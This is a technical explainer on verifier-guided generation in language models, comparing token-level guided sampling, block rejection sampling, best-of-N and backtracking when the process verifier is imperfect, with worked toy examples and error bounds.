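# Backtracking and block rejection sampling with an imperfect verifier during language-model generation

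## The setting: a language model, an imperfect verifier and the sampling methods

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in ordinary use it never revises what it has written. Verifier-guided generation adds a verifier, a second program that scores the unfinished text, and a sampling rule that uses the scores to choose which continuations to keep. The verifier is usually a trained model, so some of its scores are wrong, and these errors can add up over a long output. Researchers have worked on two remedies. One is to draw several candidate stretches of text in parallel and discard the poor ones. The other is backtracking, or erasing text already written and generating it again.

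A simple example is generating balanced brackets, where `[()]` is balanced and `([)]` is not. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on balanced strings of 32 brackets, most of them square, and then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets to complete. Such openings were rare in its training data, and only about 2.8% of its completions were balanced. If a verifier gives the string a low score after, say, 24 brackets, the sampler can act before the string is finished. The same idea applies to code. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. A script can check a finished test case with certainty, but if the line stops just after the equals sign, the verifier has to estimate how it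 will end.

### The target

The base model is the language model before a verifier is applied. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$. An output has $H$ steps, where $H is called the horizon. A step is one token unless the sampler works in larger blocks. The final reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of a finished output. In both examples, it is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. A process verifier is any program that scores an unfinished output. The usual assumption is that the final reward is correct but the process verifier is not. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) describes this as the case in many realistic settings.

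What should a guided sampler produce? One answer is the target distribution, which reweights the base model by the final reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot r(x,y).$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, this is the base model's distribution with the incorrect outputs removed and the relative odds of the correct ones unchanged. When rewards can take a range of values, Rohatgi and colleagues replace $r$ with $\exp(r/\beta)$, where a smaller $\beta$ favours high rewards more strongly. A common kind of fine-tuning, which maximises average reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model, would ideally produce this second distribution too. Guided sampling tries to reach the same distribution without changing the model's weights.

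### Why a perfect verifier would settle the matter

The true value of an unfinished text is the average final reward of the base model's completions of it:

$$V^{*}(x, y_{1:h}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,r(x, y_{1:H}) \,\big|\, y_{1:h}\,\big],$$

where $y_{1:h}$ stands for the first $h$ tokens. For the opening of 16 round brackets the true value is about 0.028, since that is how often the base model completes it correctly.

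Anyone who had the true value could sample from the target distribution exactly, one token at a time and without ever going back. To see why, add up the target probabilities of all the outputs that begin with a given prefix. The sum comes to the base model's probability of the prefix, times the prefix's true value, divided by the true value of the bare prompt. Dividing this quantity for a prefix of $h$ tokens by the same quantity for $h-1$ tokens gives the right probability for the next token:

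$$\pi^{*}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})\cdot\frac{V^{*}(x, y_{1:h})}{V^{*}(x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the sampler only needs to multiply each token's base probability by the true value of the text ending in that token, then draw a token with probability proportional to the product.

For example, suppose the base model writes three random bits and the final reward is 1 if at least one of them is 0. Seven of the eight strings qualify, and the target gives each a probability of 1/7. If the first bit is 0, success is certain and the true value is 1. If the first bit is 1, three of the four possible endings succeed and the true value is 3/4. The rule therefore picks 0 with probability 1/(1 + 3/4) = 4/7, which matches the target because four of the seven qualifying strings begin with 0.

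The verifier here reports an average rather than a yes or no, and this difference affects the output distribution. In their theoretical work, Botta and colleagues define a process verifier that returns only yes or no, according to whether the prefix can still be completed correctly. In the three-bit example, that verifier accepts either value for each of the first two bits and rejects only a 1 after `11`, so the third bit must then be 0. The string `110` therefore has probability 1/4, and each of the other six correct strings has probability 1/8. Every output is correct, but the distribution differs from the target. The total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event, is 1/4 − 1/7, or about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

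### Learning the value, and getting it wrong

Computing the true value requires averaging over every possible ending, which is infeasible for most tasks. Developers instead train an estimate of it, the learned value $\hat V$, and use that as the process verifier. They sample many complete outputs from the base model and record the final reward of each. They then cut the outputs at intermediate positions, pair every prefix with its output's final reward, and fit a model that predicts the reward from the prefix by minimising the squared error.

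The reward in a single training pair is a noisy estimate of the prefix's value, because one completion of a promising prefix may fail by chance. But the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean reward given the prefix, which is the true value. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model and perfect training, the learned value would converge to the true one.

None of those conditions holds. For the bracket task, Rohatgi and colleagues trained on 10,000 completions of the chosen opening. At a success rate of 2.8%, only around 280 of them would have carried a reward of 1, which is little evidence about what a good continuation looks like. The class of models is also limited. The same researchers used a network with a single hidden layer of eight units for a Python test-case task with a different base model. Its input was an average of the base model's internal activations over the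 tokens written so far. That network may be unable to represent the true value however much data it is trained on. Optimisation can also stop at a poor fit even where a better one exists.

Some verifier errors depend less on the training budget than on where in the text the verifier is applied. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task to isolate this effect. The base model writes bits in groups of, say, four. The first three are random, and the fourth is 0 if they contain an even number of ones and 1 otherwise. The final reward is 1 only if every fourth bit is 0. The third bit therefore determines whether the group succeeds, but to recognise this a network must compute whether a count is odd or even, which is notoriously hard to learn by gradient descent (the standard method for training neural networks). Once the fourth bit is written, the network can read the answer from it directly. In a run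 with groups of five, the networks became accurate at the last bit of each group well before they became accurate at the bit just before it. For much of training, then, the learned value was no help in choosing the decisive bit, though it was quite good at detecting a wrong choice one bit later. The task is artificial, but ordinary text probably has a similar unevenness, since a complete sentence or line of code is easier to judge than half of one.

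Botta and colleagues trained a process verifier differently for their own bracket experiments. They collected 441 strings that ended in the model's first mistake and 441 correct ones, then fitted a single linear layer to the base model's internal representation of each string. This classifier was right 93% of the time on average on held-out strings. It estimates whether the text already contains a mistake, which is not quite the true value, because the base model can almost always fail to complete a prefix correctly even when the prefix contains no mistake.

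### Four methods that never erase

The simplest method, whole-output rejection, ignores the process verifier. It draws a complete output from the base model, checks its final reward, and accepts it with probability proportional to that reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this means drawing until a correct output appears. The accepted outputs follow the target distribution exactly, however inaccurate the learned value is. But at a success rate of 2.8%, the method needs about 36 attempts on average, and success rates tend to fall sharply as outputs get longer. In general, its running time grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of target probability to base-model probability over all outputs.

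Token-level guided sampling applies the exact rule above with the learned value in place of the true value. At each position, it multiplies the base probability of every possible next token by the learned value of the text extended by that token, then draws one token in proportion to the products. Rohatgi and colleagues call this ActionLevelRS. The amount of computation now depends on the coverage coefficient of a single step, which is the largest ratio of target to base probability for any one token given the text before it. Botta and colleagues illustrate the difference from whole-output rejection with a base model that writes random bits when only the all-zeros string is correct. For a string of $D$ bits, whole-output rejection needs $2^D D$ calls to the model on average, while checking every bit with a perfect verifier and redrawing the bad ones needs $2D$. For 20 bits, that is about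 21 million calls against 40.

That saving depends on the verifier's accuracy, because each token is final once drawn and small errors in the learned value can compound from one position to the next.

The two block methods look further ahead by drawing, scoring and keeping or discarding $L$ consecutive tokens, called a block, as one unit. In each round, the base model writes $B$ candidate blocks, all continuing from the same text, and the verifier scores the text with each candidate attached. Block best-of-N keeps the candidate with the highest learned value. Block rejection sampling picks one at random, with probability proportional to learned value. Suppose four candidates score 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Block best-of-N always takes the first, while block rejection sampling takes the first 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. The sampler then permanently adds the chosen block to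 the text and starts the next round.

The choice of block length depends partly on where a verifier's score is meaningful. Botta and colleagues note that a block might be one step of a mathematical proof or one line of code, and in their test-case experiments they trained a separate verifier to score whole lines. If a single block covers the entire output, block best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N, in which the model writes several full answers and the verifier selects the one with the highest score.

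A sampler may choose among candidates at random, instead of taking the one with the best score, because the score is noisy. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to belong to a candidate that the verifier overrates, and this risk grows with the number of candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse and finds, in a constructed example where the score and the real reward diverge, that a random choice weighted towards high scores reduces it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives a similar reason for accepting candidates at random instead of always taking the top one. However, a sampler that picks in proportion to score will sometimes pick a candidate that the verifier correctly marked as poor.

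### A misleading name

Block rejection sampling is not rejection sampling in the textbook sense, and the difference affects which guarantees apply.

Textbook rejection sampling, as *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes it, draws from a convenient distribution $Q$ to sample from a desired distribution $P$. It requires a known upper bound $M$ on the ratio $P/Q$, a condition that *Ensemble Rejection Sampling* (2020) states explicitly. The sampler accepts each draw $z$ with probability $P(z)/(M\,Q(z))$ and otherwise discards it and draws again, so the number of draws is not fixed in advance. For example, if the available coin is fair and the desired coin lands heads 80% of the time, then $M$ is 1.6. The sampler accepts every head and a quarter of the tails, which makes each accepted flip heads with probability exactly 80%.

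The practical block method instead draws a fixed number of candidates, $B$, and must choose one of them, even if all are bad. In the coin example, with heads weighted four times as heavily as tails, two candidates give heads 65% of the time, four give about 74% and eight about 77%. The percentage approaches 80% as $B$ grows but never reaches it. Statisticians call this procedure importance resampling. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) also describes it that way, with approximate samples and an approximation that improves as the number of candidates grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a similar method for whole outputs, in which the weights are exponentials of the reward.

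Drawing more candidates corrects only this kind of error. As $B$ grows, the distribution of the chosen block approaches one proportional to the base probability times the learned value, which is the wrong distribution if the learned value is wrong.

Theory and practice also differ in token-level sampling. When the vocabulary is small, a program can list every token and compute the probabilities exactly. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the base model in two of the experiments by Rohatgi and colleagues, has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens. For vocabularies of that size, their theorems assume true rejection sampling with a suitable threshold, but their experiments draw 32 candidate tokens and choose one with probability proportional to its learned value. This is block rejection sampling with a block length of one, and a guarantee proved for true rejection sampling does not automatically apply to it.

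### Erasing, and where the computation goes

None of these four methods can take back text it has accepted, but backtracking methods can. In Botta and colleagues' version, the verifier checks the text after each new token. If it rejects the text, the sampler erases a fixed number of tokens and rewrites those positions, up to a set number of times per output. VGB, the algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, chooses randomly at every step among moves that include erasure, with probabilities that depend on the learned value.

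The methods also differ in how much of their work can run in parallel. Whole-output rejection is the easiest to parallelize, since no attempt depends on any other. The block methods can generate all $B$ candidates in a round at once, but the rounds must run in sequence. Token-level guided sampling and backtracking are sequential because each move starts from where the last one ended.

Step counts alone don't establish which method runs faster. Rohatgi and colleagues mostly report step counts, which measure the sampler's moves, not elapsed time. For a block method, the count is $B \times H$, the number of candidates times the number of tokens. In their bracket experiment the model writes 17 tokens (16 brackets and an end marker), so 32 candidates make 544 steps. VGB averaged about 393 steps on the same task, but its moves have to happen one after another. With blocks of one token, hardware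 that handles 32 candidates at once completes the block method's 544 steps in 17 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that parallelism, caching and the number of model calls per step all affect running time.

### One good output, or the right distribution

Someone who wants a proof of a theorem needs only one correct proof, and it matters little which. Botta and colleagues similarly define their task as producing any output that satisfies the constraint and that the base model could have generated. A test suite, however, needs different tests, because a thousand copies of the same correct test are no more useful than one. The base model's variety is then worth preserving, so the natural standard is faithful sampling, meaning that outputs follow the target distribution.

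A method can do well by one standard and badly by the other. In the three-bit example, sampling with the yes/no verifier always produces a correct string, but it produces `110` far too often. Similarly, experiments that let the sampler use the true final reward at the last position cannot compare methods by accuracy, because every output is correct, so they have to compare distributions or the time taken.

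Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where always keeping the highest-valued candidate earns less reward than sampling, even with the true value. The base model writes 20 random bits. If the first bit is 1, the final reward is always 1/512. If the first bit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. An opening 0 leads to the full reward with probability 1/1,024 under the base model, so its true value is 1/1,024, half that of an opening 1. Greedy decoding, which keeps the highest-valued token at every step, therefore starts with a 1 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Beam search, which carries several of the highest-valued prefixes forward together, gets the same reward even with 512 prefixes. A faithful sampler starts with a 0 a third of the time, and the true value then guides it to the full reward, so its average reward is above 1/3. The true value is the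 average reward when the base model continues without guidance, and a sampler that keeps receiving guidance can do much better than that average. Rohatgi and colleagues add that maximisation earns more reward in other cases.

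## Theory: how scoring errors accumulate when nothing is erased

When the verifier is the true value, token-level guided sampling reproduces the target distribution exactly, so the only open question is how much computation it needs. Rohatgi and colleagues measure this with the two coverage coefficients mentioned earlier, one for whole outputs and one for single steps:

$$C_{\text{seq}}(x) = \max_{y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad C_{\text{act}}(x) = \max_{h,\;y_{1:h}}\frac{\pi^{*}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

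Whole-output rejection needs a number of draws roughly proportional to $C_{\text{seq}}$. Token-level guided sampling needs roughly $C_{\text{act}}$ draws at each of the $H$ positions, or about $C_{\text{act}} \cdot H$ in total.

$C_{\text{seq}}$ can be exponentially larger than $C_{\text{act}}$. In the illustration by Botta and colleagues, only the all-zeros string of $H$ random bits is correct. That string has probability 1 under the target and $2^{-H}$ under the base model, so $C_{\text{seq}}$ is $2^H$. At any single position, a 0 has probability 1 under the target and 1/2 under the base model, so $C_{\text{act}}$ is only 2. An output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so $C_{\text{seq}}$ is at most $C_{\text{act}}^H$, and this example reaches that bound.

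Rohatgi and colleagues also state that $C_{\text{act}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{seq}}$, but under their definition it can. In the earlier example of three random bits, where only `111` is incorrect, the target gives each correct string probability 1/7 and the base model gives it 1/8, so $C_{\text{seq}}$ is 8/7. But after `11` the target always generates a 0, which the base model does half the time, so $C_{\text{act}}$ is 2. The per-step coefficient is the worst case over all prefixes, including ones the sampler seldom reaches. Working token by token therefore saves computation mainly on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds.

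Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on $C_{\text{seq}}$ if it can only sample from the base model and look up the rewards of finished outputs. To do better, an algorithm needs information about unfinished text. The proof uses a task in which only a small random set of the $H$-bit strings is rewarded. With a coefficient of about a million, roughly ten outputs in every million have a reward, yet the target places about 90% of its probability on them. An algorithm that checks 26,000 outputs has at most a one-in-four chance of finding one. If it finds none, it cannot distinguish this task from one with no rewarded outputs, where the target is the base model, so its output distribution cannot be close to the target in both cases.

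### What a perfect yes/no verifier adds

Botta and colleagues study the same question with their yes/no process verifier, which they assume always judges correctly whether a prefix can still satisfy the constraint. The goal is to generate any one valid output that the base model could write. They measure computation by the expected number of calls to the base model, each of which returns one token.

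The first theorem concerns generation without a process verifier. A string of $D$ bits is correct if it contains an even number of ones. The base model generates the first $D-1$ bits at random, then sets the last bit to make the number of ones odd, unless the first $D-1$ bits match a single secret string, in which case it makes the number even. The base model can therefore generate exactly one correct string. The all-zeros string is correct, but it counts only if the base model can generate it. Querying the model on a string of $D-1$ bits other than the secret one rules out only that string, so the algorithm has to search through $2^{D-1}$ candidates.

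Botta and colleagues give $2^{D-1}$ as the minimum expected number of calls. This is about twice the correct number, because a search in random order finds the secret halfway through on average. For 20 bits, the search takes about 262,000 calls instead of 524,000, though the number still grows exponentially with $D$.

The paper's process verifier does not remove this difficulty. Any string shorter than $D$ bits can still end up with an even number of ones, so the verifier accepts every prefix until the last bit. A sampler that checks each token would almost always write $D-1$ bits that don't match the secret, and then draw the same wrong final bit forever. The verifier depends only on the constraint, while the true value also depends on the base model. The true value is above zero for prefixes of the secret string and zero for all others, so a sampler guided by it would find the secret one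 bit at a time.

The second theorem of Botta and colleagues shows that generation can be hard even when the base model is trivial. They encode the knapsack problem, which is to choose some of $D$ given weights that add up to exactly $c$. Each output bit records whether to include one weight, and the base model can write any string. Checking a finished string takes only addition, but producing a correct one means solving the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size).

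A perfect process verifier does help here. At each position, the sampler can check every possible next token and keep one that the verifier accepts, which takes at most $|\Sigma| \cdot D$ verifier calls for a vocabulary of $|\Sigma|$ tokens. With two possible bits and 20 weights, that is 40 calls. However, the verifier must determine whether a partial choice of weights can still reach $c$, which is itself a knapsack problem, so the hard computation is now in the verifier instead of the generator. For a task like this, any verifier that runs quickly will probably make errors.

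### Small errors that add up

These theorems do not cover a verifier that makes mistakes. To study that case, Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the learned value is never wrong by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ in either direction:

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{V^{*}(x, y_{1:h})} \;\le\; 1+\varepsilon.$$

This assumption is generous because it must hold for every prefix, and a text with no chance of success must score exactly 0. A ratio is a natural measure of the error because token-level guided sampling depends only on the relative scores of competing tokens. If the verifier overvalues every candidate for the next token by 20%, the errors cancel, but overvaluing some candidates more than others distorts the sampler's choice.

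In their main example, the base model writes $H$ letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c. The final reward is 1 if the output contains no c, and 0 otherwise. Each remaining letter avoids c with probability 2/3, so a prefix of $h$ letters without a c has a true value of $(2/3)^{H-h}$. The target distribution is uniform over all strings of a's and b's. The learned value is correct except that it overvalues every prefix ending in a by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$.

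Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The sampler multiplies each letter's base probability by its score. Because a, b and c have the same base probability, and a and b have the same true value, the weights of a, b and c are in the ratio 1.2 to 1 to 0. The sampler never writes c, so every output is correct. But it writes a with probability 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545, instead of 0.5.

The difference is barely noticeable for one letter but becomes easy to detect over a long output, because the number of extra a's grows in proportion to $H$, while the random variation in the count grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$. The table below shows the effect for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Its figures are calculated from the example, using a normal approximation for the total variation distance, and do not come from Rohatgi and colleagues.

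| Letters in the output | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, sampler | Total variation distance | Probability of a string with equal a's and b's, relative to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 8.7 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 50 | 54.5 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 400 | 200 | 218.2 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 872.7 | 0.93 | 0.001 |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in general, the distance grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it nears its maximum. If the output becomes four times as long, the verifier's error has to halve to keep the distance steady.

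The last column matters to anyone who wants varied outputs. About half of the target's probability lies on strings with no more a's than b's. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the sampler's probability to the target's for each of these strings shrinks exponentially with length. At 1,600 letters, the sampler produces a string with equal numbers of a's and b's less than 1/700 as often as a faithful sampler would, so recovering such strings by drawing more outputs takes many more samples.

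Errors in different directions don't cancel out in this example. Suppose the verifier overvalues a at some positions and b at others, in a fixed pattern. Swapping the names of the letters at the second set of positions turns this into the original example, so the distance from the target is the same. The output would have a normal number of a's overall, but at each position the letter the verifier overvalues would appear too often.

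Whole-output rejection avoids this bias but is impractical here. The target gives each correct string probability $2^{-H}$ and the base model gives it $3^{-H}$, so $C_{\text{seq}}$ is $1.5^H$, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$ attempts for 100 letters. Token-level guided sampling is fast on this task because its per-step coefficient is only 1.5, but the verifier's errors bias its output. Later experiments show that trained verifiers also produce biased outputs on this task.

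### A score that arrives one token late

The second example involves a different kind of mistake. The base model writes $H$ random bits, and the final reward is the fraction that are 1. Rohatgi and colleagues use the exponential form of the target with $\beta = 1/H$, so each 1 multiplies the output's weight by $e \approx 2.718$. Under the target distribution, each bit is therefore 1 with probability $e/(1+e)$, or about 0.73.

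The learned value is the true value delayed by one step. Its score for a text of $h$ bits is the true value of the first $h-1$ bits:

$$\hat V(y_{1:h}) = V^{*}(y_{1:h-1}).$$

The score is never off by more than a factor of 2. It is about 1.86 times too high when the latest bit is 0 and about 1.46 times too low when it is 1. But the sampler chooses the next bit by comparing two texts that differ only in that bit, and the delayed score does not depend on that bit. Both texts get the same score, so the sampler picks each with probability 1/2, as the base model does without guidance.

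The outputs therefore follow the base model's distribution exactly, and their average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.73 under the target. After subtracting the penalty for departing from the base model, the target scores about 0.62 and the sampler still scores 0.5. This shortfall, called the regret, is $\log((1+e)/2) - 1/2$, or about 0.12, at any length. However, the sampler's distribution moves further from the target as outputs get longer, and at 100 bits the total variation distance between them is above 0.98.

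The verifier does provide useful information in this example. After the next bit, the score is $e$ times higher if the previous bit was 1 than if it was 0. Token-level guided sampling cannot use this information, because by then both options contain the same previous bit and its effect on the scores cancels out. To use it, a sampler must either postpone choosing the bit, as longer blocks do, or go back and change it.

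A similar delay occurs in the task described earlier, where every fourth bit shows whether the previous three contained an odd number of ones. Suppose the learned value reflects a group's failure only once the fourth bit is written. The sampler then chooses the third bit, which decides the outcome, without guidance, and the fourth follows automatically. Each group succeeds with probability 1/2, so ten groups all succeed with probability 1/1,024, the same as for the unguided base model. This case is worse than the delayed reward above because a prefix that can no longer succeed has a true value of 0 but a learned value above 0, so no finite factor bounds the error.

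### How bad it can get

The examples show that errors can grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove limits on that growth for token-level guided sampling. Write $\kappa$ for the largest factor by which the learned value is wrong, so that $\kappa = 1+\varepsilon$ above. If the vocabulary is small enough to list every token, the total variation distance between the sampler's output distribution $\hat\pi$ and the target satisfies

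$$D_{\text{TV}}(\hat\pi, \pi^{*}) \;\le\; H\sqrt{2\log\kappa}.$$

The proof first bounds the error at a single position. There, the sampler's probability for a token is the target's probability multiplied by two error factors, one from the error in that token's score and one from dividing by the total of all the scores. Each factor is at most $\kappa$, so no token is more than $\kappa^2$ times as likely as it should be, and the two next-token distributions are within $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$ of each other. The proof then bounds the total distance over all $H$ positions by the sum of the distances at each one.

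With a large vocabulary, the sampler uses a variant of rejection sampling at each position. It estimates the average score of the possible next tokens from a sample, uses that estimate to set its acceptance probabilities, and stops after a fixed number of draws. This adds a small error. More computation can reduce that error but not the main term, $H\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$. The number of draws rises by a factor of about $\kappa^2$ because the sampler has to allow for scores that are too high, so a poor verifier makes the method slower as well as less accurate.

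The bound is weak. With $\kappa = 1.2$, it is already about 1.21 for a two-token output, though total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The actual distance in the three-letter example at that length is under 0.05.

A tighter bound follows from the same first step, though Rohatgi and colleagues do not state it. The sampler's probability for each token lies between $1/\kappa^2$ and $\kappa^2$ times the target's. Distributions that close have a Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities) of at most $2(\log\kappa)^2$. Divergences add up from one position to the next, giving at most $2H(\log\kappa)^2$ for the whole output. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. The result is

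$$D_{\text{TV}}(\hat\pi, \pi^{*}) \;\le\; \sqrt{H}\,\log\kappa.$$

For small errors, $\log\kappa$ is close to $\varepsilon$, so this matches the $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ growth of the three-letter example up to a constant. That example is therefore close to the worst case for small errors of this kind. Even so, to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, the learned value would have to be within about 0.3% of the true value for every prefix.

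For the exponential form of the target, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the regret by $2H\beta\log\kappa$ when the vocabulary is small. If $\beta\log\hat V$, the learned value converted to the reward scale, is always within 0.01 of its correct value, the bound over 100 tokens is 2, which is useless if rewards run from 0 to 1.

The paper gives a version of the three-letter example in which the regret grows in proportion to $H$, so no analysis could remove that dependence. Its calculation overstates the regret when the error is small, because it leaves out negative terms in the divergence. With them, each position contributes an amount proportional to the square of the error, measured relative to $\beta$. Halving a small error therefore cuts the regret to about a quarter, but it still grows with length.

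### The exception: scores that agree with one another

There is one kind of imperfect verifier whose errors do not build up in this way. A learned value is consistent if the score of every unfinished text equals the average score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

$$\hat V(x, y_{1:h-1}) = \sum_{y_h} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(x, y_{1:h}).$$

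The true value of a partial output always equals the average of the values one step later, taken over the base model's possible next steps. A learned value can satisfy the same equation and still be wrong. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that each score is then the average score of the base model's completions from that point. The learned value is therefore the exact value function for a different final reward, namely its own score for the finished text.

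Token-level guided sampling with a consistent verifier therefore samples exactly from the target distribution for that other reward, so we only need to bound the distance between the two targets. If the learned value is within a factor of $\kappa$ on finished outputs, no output is more than $\kappa^2$ times as likely as it should be. Rohatgi and colleagues conclude that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$, apart from the small sampling error with large vocabularies. This bound does not depend on output length. With $\kappa = 1.2$, it is 0.60 for ten tokens or ten thousand. The sharper argument above lowers it to $\log\kappa$, or 0.18.

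The three-letter verifier fails the consistency test. When the text so far ends in b, its score is correct, but the average score of its extensions is 10% too high. When the text ends in a, its score is 20% too high, but the average score of its extensions is again only 10% too high. A consistent verifier that favoured a at every position would have to compound the errors from earlier letters. At 100 letters, its score for a string of all a's would be $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million, times its score for a string of all b's. A 20% limit on the error in each score rules this out. The inconsistent verifier stays within the limit because only the latest letter inflates its score, even though the sampler has already used inflated scores to choose the earlier letters.

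Consistency can be built in by training a second language model, $\tilde\pi$, and defining the learned value through the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's:

$$\hat V(x, y_{1:h}) = \hat V(x, y_{1:h-1})\cdot\frac{\tilde\pi(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

The second model's next-token probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency equation holds automatically. Rohatgi and colleagues call this an implicit value function and suggest that this is why other researchers found such verifiers more effective at guiding individual tokens.

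However, guiding the base model with this verifier gives the same outputs as sampling from the second model directly, so the second model must be trained to be close to the target over whole outputs. If it is slightly wrong at every token, the ratio $\kappa$ for a finished output can grow exponentially with length. Although $H$ does not appear in the bound, a small $\kappa$ may be much harder to achieve. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that implicit values may be harder to learn.

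The true values that verifiers approximate are consistent with each other, but the usual regression training doesn't force the verifiers' scores to be. In the bracket experiment, for instance, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a separate network for each length of text. The networks that score ten and eleven brackets learn from the same completions, but their errors differ.

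## Theory: what parallel blocks can and cannot correct

Longer blocks can also limit the build-up of errors, because the sampler makes fewer choices per output and an inconsistent verifier has fewer chances to bias the text. But acceptable blocks become rarer as they get longer, so the sampler needs more candidates to find one.

### Block length against number of candidates

In the theory of Rohatgi and colleagues, a step can be a single token or a chunk of tokens. Their bound for token-level guided sampling therefore also applies to a sampler that draws whole blocks. They do not work out this case, so what follows is a derivation from the published bound. With blocks of $L$ tokens, the sampler makes $H/L$ choices instead of $H$, and the bound becomes

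$$D_{\text{TV}}(\hat\pi, \pi^{*}) \;\le\; \frac{H}{L}\sqrt{2\log\kappa}.$$

The sharper version from the previous section becomes $\sqrt{H/L}\,\log\kappa$. The learned value also has to be accurate only where a block ends.

The bound assumes that the sampler draws each block with probability exactly proportional to its base probability times its learned value. Meeting this assumption requires more candidates for longer blocks, because the number needed rises with the per-step coverage coefficient, which can grow from $C_{\text{act}}$ to $C_{\text{act}}^L$ for a block and to $C_{\text{act}}^H$ for a whole output.

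The three-letter task, where the verifier overvalues any text ending in "a" by 20%, shows both effects. When the sampler compares whole blocks, this error affects only the last letter of each block. An output of 400 letters in blocks of four therefore has 100 biased letters instead of 400, and its distance from the target falls from 0.64 to 0.35.

However, a random block of four letters avoids the forbidden letter c with probability $(2/3)^4$, or 0.198, and a block of eight with probability 0.039. If the sampler draws 32 candidates per block, every candidate contains a c about 0.1% of the time with blocks of four and about 28% of the time with blocks of eight. The table gives figures for a 400-letter output, calculated from the example.

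| Block length | Choices per output | Distance from target, unlimited candidates | Chance that all 32 candidates contain a c | Chance that the whole output avoids c, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.64 | negligible | almost 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.48 | 0.000001% | almost 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.25 | 28% | 1 in 13 million |
| 16 | 25 | 0.18 | 95% | negligible |

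To give the whole output a 90% chance of avoiding c, the sampler needs 32 candidates per block of four letters, 155 per block of eight and about 3,600 per block of 16. With a budget of 32 candidates per block, the longest blocks that work here are about four letters, and they remove a little under half of the distance.

$C_{\text{act}}^L$ is an upper bound on a block's coverage coefficient, and the actual value can be much smaller. In the task with groups of four bits, half of the groups the base model generates succeed. A block that covers exactly one group therefore has a coverage coefficient of 2, compared with the bound of $2^4 = 16$, and 32 candidates are more than enough.

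Where the blocks end can matter more than how long they are. Suppose again that the learned value reflects a group's failure only at the fourth bit, one bit after the decisive one. Token-level guided sampling then almost never gets all ten groups right, but blocks of four almost always do, because each block contains both the decisive bit and the bit where the value reflects the result. Blocks of five succeed only a quarter of the time, because in two of the ten groups a block ends just after the decisive bit.

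Blocks also help when the score arrives one token late. With blocks of four bits, the score covers the first three bits of each block, so only the fourth is drawn without guidance. With unlimited candidates, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for the target, and the regret falls from 0.12 to 0.03.

### Finite pools and fixed openings

Block rejection sampling has two further sources of error, one of which is the finite number of candidates. In the earlier coin example, where the target is 80% heads and the candidates come from a fair coin, 32 candidates give heads about 79.4% of the time. The difference is trivial for one choice, but over 1,600 such choices the total variation distance from the target reaches about 0.24, even though the scores are exact. The number of candidates has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of choices to keep this distance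 constant.

A small pool also weakens the verifier's influence, which can help or hurt. In the three-letter task with blocks of eight, about half of the successful rounds contain only one candidate without a c. The sampler must take that candidate, so the verifier's preference for a has no effect in those rounds.

The other source of error is an early mistake that no later block can undo. In the example with blocks of five, the fifteenth bit is wrong half the time. The failure becomes detectable at the next bit, but by then all 32 candidates continue the same failed text and score 0, so drawing even 32,000 would not help. A poor opening causes a milder form of the same problem, because later rounds compare its continuations only with each other.

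No published guarantee appears to cover block rejection sampling by itself, with a fixed number of candidates and an imperfect verifier. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the method among the proposed remedies for verifier error and states that only backtracking had provable guarantees. The bound derived above does not cover this case because it assumes exact draws. The closest results apply either to block sampling with an added correction step or to a different parallel method.

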